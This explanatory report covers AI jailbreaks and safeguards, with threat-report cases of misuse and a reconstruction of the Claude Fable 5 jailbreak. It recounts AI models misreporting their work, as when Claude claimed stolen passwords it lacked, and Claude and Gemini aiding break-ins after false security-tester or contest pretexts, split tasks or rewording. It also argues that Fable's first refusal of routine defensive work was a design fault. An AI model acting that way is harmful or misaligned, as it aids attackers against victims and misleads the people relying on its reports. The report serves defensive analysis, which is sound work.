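# AI jailbreaks, misuse and security work: how to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate

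## What a jailbreak is and which safeguards it gets past

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and gets help the developer meant the model to refuse. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent harmful help: training the model to refuse, running smaller AI systems that read conversations and block parts of them, banning abusive accounts, and limiting who may use the most capable versions. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build their heaviest safeguards around cyberattacks and around biological and chemical weapons, because their strongest models can now give attackers real help in both fields.

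Suppose a developer trains a bookshop's chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines. The customer then asks for a short school play in which the detective reads the last chapter aloud, and the chatbot writes it, including the murderer's name. The customer got the answer without breaking into the system or changing any code, by asking for it in a form that the training did not cover.

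People also use "jailbreak" for harmless tricks, such as making a model reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In a post on the cyber safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic treats these as out of scope and notes that it publishes its system prompts itself.

Much of the evidence on jailbreaks comes from computer security, so this section uses some of that field's terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a proof of concept is a small exploit written to show that the flaw is real. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, for which a jailbreak gets real help. The choice matters a great deal because a jailbreak that works on 1% of independent attempts has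 about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries.

### Prompt injection and stripped models

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection the user is usually the victim of someone who hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model then follows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, calls this "indirect" prompt injection. It also describes a "direct" kind, in which users try to override the developer's instructions, and this is much closer to a jailbreak. Resistance to one kind of attack is poor evidence of resistance to the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, scored 1.000 out of 1 against instructions hidden in connected services and 0.910 against those in search results and function calls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the same model refused only 59% of requests in a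 set of cyber jailbreak tests.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone with suitable hardware can train the refusals away without any clever prompting. The classifiers, account bans and access limits run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the download, and later fixes don't reach the copy. Distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the outputs of the first, can have a similar result. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the second model may learn the capabilities without the safeguards.

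### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user with no special access asks GPT-5.6 Sol to search a stranger's live network for vulnerabilities and chain them into a working break-in. OpenAI's policy forbids this. Several separate mechanisms enforce the policy, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described most of them three months earlier.

The first safeguard is refusal training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to turn down requests that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive acts, such as deploying malware or stealing credentials, and GPT-5.6 continues this. The model can see the whole conversation, but its only information about the user is what the user types, which may be false. Jailbreaks also work most directly on this layer, because the network that reads the attacker's words is the one that must refuse them. The newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests, compared with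 59% for Sol. Some of that gap may come from the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote OpenAI's own fixed set of test prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so older models were bound to score badly on them.

The next safeguard is a fast topic classifier. A classifier here is a smaller AI system that scans requests, answers or the model's internal signals for what looks harmful. This one checks only whether a conversation touches cybersecurity or biology, not whether it is harmful, and that simpler check can run on every conversation. A request that hides its subject well enough could get past it and never reach the more careful layer behind it.

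OpenAI calls that careful layer a safety reasoner. It is a model trained to classify answers against a list of threats and block the high-risk ones. For ordinary users, it also blocks some work with legitimate uses, including large-scale automated vulnerability research and chained exploit development. OpenAI tested the two stages together on deliberately hard examples, many of them borderline, and they caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. Ordinary traffic should be easier to classify. The reasoner still has only text to go on, so it can't distinguish a hired security tester from an attacker if both write the same request.

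How much of the conversation a classifier reads also matters. Anthropic's first classifiers judged the user's messages and the model's answers separately, and attackers learned to split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or to have the answer written in harmless vocabulary. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a single classifier reading both sides together cut successful attempts by human red-teamers by more than half, but raised compute use by 50%. To reduce this, Anthropic added a first stage that uses little compute, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The first stage can tolerate more false alarms because an alarm leads to a second check, not a refusal.

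GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Terra also have classifiers that check their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it produces each word. Luna, the smallest model, does not. If the pattern suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. OpenAI has to train these classifiers afresh for each model because the patterns differ. Activation checks are appealing because a model must work out what a disguised request means to answer it usefully, and that meaning leaves traces in the activations even when the wording is innocent. Anthropic, which uses a similar method, found that activation checks and text classifiers catch different things, and that attackers have a harder time manipulating the internal signals than the final output. Neither activation checks nor text classifiers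 can establish whether the network in our example belongs to the user.

Account-level enforcement covers a longer period, since weeks of attempts to chain exploits are stronger evidence of misuse than a single question about a flaw. OpenAI can respond with extra monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for special access, a suspension or a ban. These responses tend to come after the model has given some answers, and OpenAI itself calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". When another company builds a product on the model, OpenAI can single out one abusive customer of that company only if the company labels its traffic by user.

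Tiered access takes into account who is asking, which the text of a request cannot establish. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, people and organisations can verify their identity to get help with more sensitive defensive work. OpenAI still monitors their use and withholds the highest-risk help. Verification makes misuse easier to trace, but it cannot guarantee what someone does with an exploit afterwards.

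### The safety margin

A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which the system blocks a request. Harmful and harmless requests overlap in their scores, so no cut-off separates them cleanly. If 100,000 security requests arrive in a day and 50 are harmful, a high cut-off might block 40 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. A lower cut-off might block eight more harmful requests, but also 2,800 more harmless ones.

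Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places requests on a line from clearly benign, through ambiguous, to clearly harmful. The natural place to start blocking is where the ambiguous requests begin, but Anthropic deliberately starts closer to the benign end. The requests between those two points form the safety margin. They are probably harmless, but the classifier blocks them so that fewer harmful ones get through. Each harmless request blocked is a false positive, and defenders bear much of the resulting burden. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and it lets users retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

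Moving a classifier's cut-off reduces either wrongly blocked requests or missed harmful ones at the expense of the other, but a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the rules that define the classifier's scope and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests now fall back to a weaker model. The post gives no figure for how often the new classifier catches harmful requests, and says only that it still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use material (useful for both defence and attack, or for both medicine and weapons). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a looser one.

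### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ in how far they get along Anthropic's line. Some get only into the safety margin, where the system should block requests even though they are very unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic calls these minor jailbreaks, and it includes among them the one over which the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. The upper limit of this group is unclear. In the diagram's caption, minor jailbreaks stay within the margin, but in the main text they extend "sometimes into ambiguously harmful behavior". A wider margin also blocks more harmless behaviour that a jailbreak could unblock, so a cautious developer should expect more reports of jailbreaks, many of them trivial.

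A narrow harmful jailbreak gets past the safety margin and unblocks one specific behaviour that the developer actually meant to stop. Anthropic rates most of these jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because the attacker gets only that behaviour.

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, so the attacker does not have to start again for each request. Testers define "universal" differently. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's newer classifiers, an attack had to get answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's, and none did in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-5.6 used a looser first test, which required forbidden output on multiple examples, before trying the attack on longer tasks. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak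 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition used. The claim may also stop being true, since Anthropic itself thinks perfect resistance is out of reach for now and expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI says it worries much less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, because serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of steps and the effort grows exponentially if an attacker needs a new jailbreak at each one. This argument depends on safeguards that penalize failed attempts, chiefly account bans. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and one failure ends the operation, a 50-step attack succeeds about once in 200 tries. If the attacker can simply repeat failed steps, the same attack takes about 56 attempts across all the steps, which is unlikely to deter them.

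### Bare model and deployed product

The bare model's only safeguard is its refusal training, and the deployed product adds all the other layers. A jailbreak that defeats the bare model can fail against the product, because the wording that gets the model to comply has no effect on a separate system reading the same exchange. In the bookshop example, a second program that blocks any answer containing the murderer's name would block the school play, however the request was worded. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same input.

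To measure the effect of its safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak that its automated red-teaming had found and ran it on CyberGym, a benchmark of security tasks, with hundreds of tool calls per task. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With the first version of the safeguards switched on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further protections, it solved none. That last result covers only one attack, which the engineers had already studied. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had unusually detailed access to the safeguards, found universal cyber jailbreaks against the protected system in every round of its own tests, and it expects more testing to find similar ones.

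Most published jailbreak scores describe the model without its surrounding safeguards. The jailbreak sections of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards both warn that they measure only one layer. Demonstrations on social media often have the same limit. When the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced in June 2026 that he had "liberated" Fable 5, Anthropic replied, in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that getting a model past its conversational refusals leaves the independent classifiers running. It added that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs. Anthropic has an interest in that reading, but Fable 5 hands sensitive requests to an older, weaker model, so a screenshot from a Fable 5 session may show the weaker model's output.

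Strong system-level safeguards can also hide a model's own failure to refuse harmful requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version with the system-level classifiers off rarely refused the requests in one biology misuse benchmark, while every version with full production safeguards refused them all. A tester with access only to the finished product would have missed this weakness. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on that benchmark.

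## How attackers have used jailbroken models

SecureBio and the other testers in the previous section had the developer's permission to look for weaknesses. Security companies also run their own demonstrations. In July 2026, Cato Networks gave GPT-5.5 a single instruction and a test network built to resemble a typical company's. *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the model, drawing on six earlier experiments, gained administrator control in about 40 minutes. Such results help estimate what a model can do, but the tests involve no victim, and the testers don't have to hide from the developer. Deciding which harms safeguards must prevent requires evidence about real attacks. Much of the public evidence comes from the threat reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which describe people the companies caught misusing their models.

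### Attackers who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

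The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as write code. It connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools and wrote software that split each attack into small tasks for many copies of Claude. Claude searched the targets' networks for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic estimates from the speed and volume of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The humans picked the targets and approved the riskier steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

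Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The attack eventually went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying organisations that the group had attacked. Refusal training had failed to stop the group, and monitoring over a longer period caught it only after the break-ins had happened.

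Claude often overstated what it had found. It sometimes claimed to have working passwords when it did not, or presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code in a similar way to extort money. Anthropic thinks the operation affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it. Claude Code scanned thousands of possible entry points, gave advice during live break-ins and disguised malware as Microsoft software. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.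 Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally passed $500,000.

This criminal also claimed to be an authorised security tester working under support contracts. The claim was in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code consulted throughout, so the criminal had to write it only once. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this type of activity, but does not explain what first alerted it.

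Attackers have tried similar stories on Google's Gemini models. In a case Google reported in November 2025, someone asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system that an attacker had already broken into, and Gemini declined to give details. The person then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, in which players attack practice systems, and Gemini gave help that an attacker could use on the real system. The same person kept using this story for several weeks, including for phishing. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a more recent example. UNC2814, one of several groups that Google links to China or North Korea, told Gemini to act as a security auditor and used it to look for flaws in the software of routers and other devices.

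These stories work because a model cannot check them. The contest case is the best evidence that the story made the difference, because the same person asked with and without it.

The extortionist and the supposed contest player each used one story for many steps, which puts these pretexts closer to universal jailbreaks than to narrow ones. OpenAI's argument, described earlier, that a long attack becomes impractical depends on the attacker needing a new jailbreak at each step. Most of these cases date from 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI put much heavier cyber safeguards on their strongest models, so the same stories may achieve less today.

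### The 2026 campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, including four large break-in campaigns.

Russian spies, probably the group known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. The spies used Claude at every stage, from drawing up lists of targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote the code until the software no longer detected it. The spies took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency.

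Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion gang, relied mostly on stolen passwords and login tokens. One of them broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, the criminals went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

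A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. It also had Claude search security products and network equipment around the clock for unknown vulnerabilities, and one search found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

In the last campaign, one French-speaking activist targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organisations, and breached at least 14. The activist combined the stolen data with older leaks and published a tool for searching by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

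Most of the harm in these campaigns came from their scale. The methods were largely familiar, such as phishing, using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched software, but Claude did work that would once have required a team. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion the previous October, that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities.

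The second half of that view has become harder to defend. The activist used Claude to write an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and it worked on at least four sites. The Chinese-speaking team's own lab tests confirmed several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product. Google found criminals preparing to use an exploit that it believes they developed with AI. The exploit let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check on a popular administration tool. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw, which may have prevented mass use of the exploit.

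Safeguards therefore have to prevent a model from doing long stretches of routine attack work and from helping attackers discover new flaws. A reported jailbreak that produces one answer about one vulnerability provides only a small part of what these attackers had, which was days or weeks of work from a model that could act on live networks.

Anthropic describes no pretext in any of the four campaigns and does not explain what first alerted it. Claude may have seldom refused because most of the requests looked like ordinary software and security work, or Anthropic may have left out the methods so that others could not copy them. If Claude seldom refused, the attackers hardly needed a jailbreak, and making Claude harder to jailbreak would have done little to stop them.

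Anthropic gives more detail on some smaller operations in which Claude did refuse requests. One user in Iran used free accounts to build phishing pages and spyware targeting other people in the country. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks across several sessions. The safeguards also blocked many requests from a weapons team in Yemen, but the team got help with rocket guidance software by hiding its purpose and splitting up the work. The team later test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

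Other users kept asking after a refusal. In China, a user whom Anthropic links to a police academy wanted a report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In a Malaysian election-manipulation scheme, the operator responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording and kept building the same thing.

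These methods are all simple. The attackers mostly lied about their purpose, divided the work or tried again, whereas professional red-teamers may spend hundreds of hours on a single system.

### Other ways to get the same help

Many attackers never have to get past a refusal. Google observes that attackers most often use AI models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two networks, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw cartoons about American electricity prices, data centres and tariffs. A model has little reason to refuse a request for a comment about electricity prices. ChatGPT did refuse to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. The posts attracted little attention.

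A user can be refused one task and bring the model another that looks routine. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported on a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

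Software work is even harder to police, because code for a harmful system often looks like any other code. Claude refused explicit requests from two Iranian security units to profile people, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many of their requests to build surveillance tools. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to engineer a system for monitoring about 25 million phone lines. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, giving it instructions that looked like those for an ordinary role-play app. The profiles talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks, and the deception was not visible within any single conversation.

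These cases can be hard to distinguish from jailbreaks, since concealing a purpose is also a kind of deception. One way is to ask whether the model would have refused the plain version of the request. The contest player's first request failed, so the story was a jailbreak. A request to debug a database usually succeeds whatever the database is for, so it needs no jailbreak. Tests that count only how often a model resists jailbreaks will miss misuse of this kind.

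Attackers also use stolen and resold accounts, which mainly make account bans less effective. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model and bills the key's owner. Someone who steals a key gets free computing power, and the activity appears to come from the owner, but the model still refuses anything it would refuse the owner. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Google has seen groups try to automate the creation of premium accounts and pool accounts from several developers, so that losing one matters less.

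An attacker who steals an account might not need a jailbreak if the account's owner had trusted access to a less restricted model. Some attackers want this kind of access. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, using stolen keys and similar techniques against each one. The group said it wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. According to Anthropic, every attempt to reach that model failed.

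Attackers can also move to a model with weaker safeguards. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The block led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would normally refuse went to a more permissive model.

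Attackers blocked from a strong model sometimes have to use one that is much less useful. A researcher planning risky bird-flu experiments used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models. Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable by training on its answers. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, so Zhipu switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. In cases like these, the worse the attacker's next choice is, the more a developer's safeguards reduce harm.

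Attackers can run downloadable models without the developer's involvement. The Malian system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account ended Claude's engineering help but left the system working. OpenAI notes that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese models with downloadable weights, run on local machines. Developers can't see what happens on those machines, so this use rarely appears in their threat reports, which doesn't mean that it is rare.

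### How often attackers needed a jailbreak

None of these threat reports contains a count of successful jailbreaks. Working one out would require the number of harmful requests, the share the model refused, how many refused requests succeeded after the user changed the story or wording, and how many harmful requests were never refused. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that figure combines scams, hacking and covert influence, and it includes networks whether or not they needed a jailbreak. The figure of nine refusals in ten from the Iran case describes one user. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of requests, so the figure could be a rate across thousands of requests or a literal count of ten.

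The closest thing to a measured success rate comes from an AI company that wanted to train its own model on Claude's hidden reasoning, the working a model does before it answers. The company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Anthropic reports that the vast majority failed but some worked, and that the company then used those techniques in a larger campaign. Extracting reasoning is a different goal from getting help with a cyberattack, but the case shows that a low success rate can be misleading, because an attacker who finds one method that works can stop searching and reuse it.

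The published cases show a rough pattern but can't support percentages. People who openly asked for forbidden help were often refused and needed some deception or persistence to get it, while people who asked for software, translation or research often got it without either.

The record also has a strong selection effect. Anthropic warns that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Its detection of GTG-1002 depended on how long the attack lasted, so a short, careful attack would have been harder to notice. The most worrying jailbreaks are those that also defeat the monitoring, and they would leave no case to publish.

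Each developer also sees only how its own models are used. Google does not think the criminals with the login exploit used Gemini. The style of their code, including tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score, led Google to infer that they had used some AI model. Nobody outside the group knows which model it was, or whether the criminals had to jailbreak it.

Developers also have an interest in what they publish. A dramatic case makes a company's model look powerful, and a case that ends in a ban makes its safeguards look effective. Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber operations on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Zhipu's retreat from Fable suggests that the heavier safeguards helped. But Fable was available for only part of the period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it found.

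Some details come from sources other than Anthropic. An outside research group tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya, which appears to have been entirely domestic. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on a method that the Russian spies used to reach hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi systems. Outsiders can confirm parts of an attack this way, but they usually cannot see the attackers' conversations with the model, so readers mostly have to rely on Anthropic for how much of the work Claude did and whether it refused at first.

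## Working out what a reported jailbreak did: the Claude Fable 5 case

Much of the evidence about the reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 is also second-hand, because the Amazon researchers who found it described it in a report that remains private. The only outside expert to describe the report in detail received her copy from Anthropic, which badly wanted its best model back on sale. US officials had to defend a decision they had made in about a day. The accounts still agree on enough for us to reconstruct roughly what the researchers did and check what other people concluded from it.

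### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Since April it had offered an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to members of Project Glasswing, because it considered the model too good at exploiting vulnerabilities for a wider release. Glasswing is a programme in which selected companies find and patch flaws in critical software before attackers find them. Anthropic judged Fable 5 safe to release to everyone. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners, including Amazon.

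Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model through distillation. When one triggers, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions had no such switch, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos 5. On a set of cyberattack tasks, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress, but that test did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

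In cybersecurity, then, the safeguards account for the whole difference between the two models. The more of that difference a jailbreak of Fable removes, the more serious it is. A universal jailbreak could give an attacker something close to Mythos 5, while a minor one might give only capabilities that are already openly available from other models.

Some press descriptions make these hard to tell apart. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that Amazon had managed to "access portions of" Mythos that threatened national security. Every answer from Fable, even a birthday poem, comes from the model behind Mythos, so reaching "portions" of Mythos is alarming only if they include the abilities that had led Anthropic to hold the model back.

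### From release to restoration

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its release and found a way past its cyber safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He added that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

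Officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June. A source at the company told Axios that the officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. But a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". According to the same Politico account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the jailbreak was narrow, asked for more time and information, and made no commitment to withdraw the models.

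The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

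On Sunday 14 June more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. Nearly 150 people had signed within days. Their central point about Mythos-class models, quoted in Kahn (2026), *'Fix this code'*, was that "they are not uniquely good at these tasks", meaning finding flaws and turning them into working exploits. The signatories were experienced, but the only one known to have read Amazon's report was Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security. The letter is therefore weak evidence about this particular jailbreak, though it is good evidence of what security workers already do with AI models.

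On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. His letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials mainly worried about who could use the model's abilities, since they knew who the approved Mythos users were but could not know who would use Fable. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier.

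### What the researchers did

The fullest description of the report comes from Moussouris, in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She set up Microsoft's first bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

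The researchers used open-source software with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code with deliberately planted ones. They gave the code to Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model and asked the models to "review the code for security issues". Fable refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable complied. Through several manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

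A fix can be useful to an attacker because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Suppose a bookshop's website accepts any number as the quantity in an order, so a customer who orders minus three books gets a refund for books they never bought. The repaired version rejects quantities below one. Anyone who compares the two versions can see what the flaw was, even if the model never described it.

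A script that tests a security fix can also serve as a proof of concept for an attack. To check the repair, the test script orders minus three books and confirms that the website rejects the order. If an attacker runs the same script against a shop that hasn't installed the repair, the shop pays out.

This probably explains why people described the report's most worrying content differently. Moussouris wrote of scripts that test patches. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cited several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centred on Fable writing "proofs of concept". Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that in one case the model had produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. All three may be describing the same scripts.

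In Moussouris's account, people did much of the work of turning Fable's output into scripts, whereas in Anthropic's the model itself produced the exploit code. If Moussouris's account is complete, an attacker using this technique would still need the skill to do the last part by hand, but they would need less skill if Fable wrote the exploit unaided. Neither account has enough detail to settle how much the model did, which is one of the first things to ask researchers who report a jailbreak.

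The choice of code also limits what the test could show. The researchers knew where the flaws were, so they could recognise a correct answer, whereas an attacker looking at unfamiliar software has to sort real flaws from false alarms. Models may also have read about the publicly listed flaws during training. They can't have read about the planted ones, but a person planting flaws for a test may well choose recognisable ones. On 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities the company had seen as few, minor, simple and previously known. The test showed that a change of wording could get Fable to do a kind of work it had just refused, but it was a poor measure of how well Fable would do that work on difficult software.

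### Whether it was a jailbreak at all

Moussouris denies that the researchers got past a safeguard. She points out that defenders constantly ask for bugs to be fixed, want to know why the fix matters, and need tests to confirm that it works. In her view, Fable was doing what its makers intended.

By the usual definition it was a jailbreak, though a small one. The model refused the plain request but answered a reworded one, which gave the researchers much of what they had originally wanted. Anthropic accepts that the technique got past its safeguards, and describes the result as a "borderline case" that involved only routine defensive work. Moussouris's real objection is to the first refusal. If defenders need a model that fixes security bugs, it is hard to justify one that refuses to look for them, and the inconsistency between the two answers is more a fault in the safeguards' design than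 a success for an attacker.

Anthropic's own classification isn't entirely clear either. It counts the Amazon technique as a minor jailbreak, the kind that mostly stays within the safety margin. But in the caption to its diagram of the classifiers, Anthropic gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an *ambiguous* request, which is one step closer to harm than the safety margin. Its example of a clearly harmful request is building a chain of exploits. The Amazon technique was used to find several vulnerabilities and write one exploit demonstration, which seems to fall between those two examples. That is still far from the worst cases, but "safety margin" may be slightly generous.

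### Anthropic's replication

Anthropic's main technical argument was that other models could do the same thing. After reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, it published the names of models that had matched Fable's results.

| Model | Found the same vulnerabilities | Produced the same exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
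| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not named | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Not named | Yes |

Anthropic wrote that "many less capable models" had found the vulnerabilities and named three as examples, so a gap in the middle column doesn't mean that a model failed. For the exploit demonstration, it listed all eight models it tested and said that every one had succeeded.

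The range of models is the most persuasive part of the evidence. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and Kimi K2.7 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which a US directive to Anthropic does not affect. If all of these models can write the same demonstration, it was probably easy to write, and an attacker would have gained very little by getting it from Fable.

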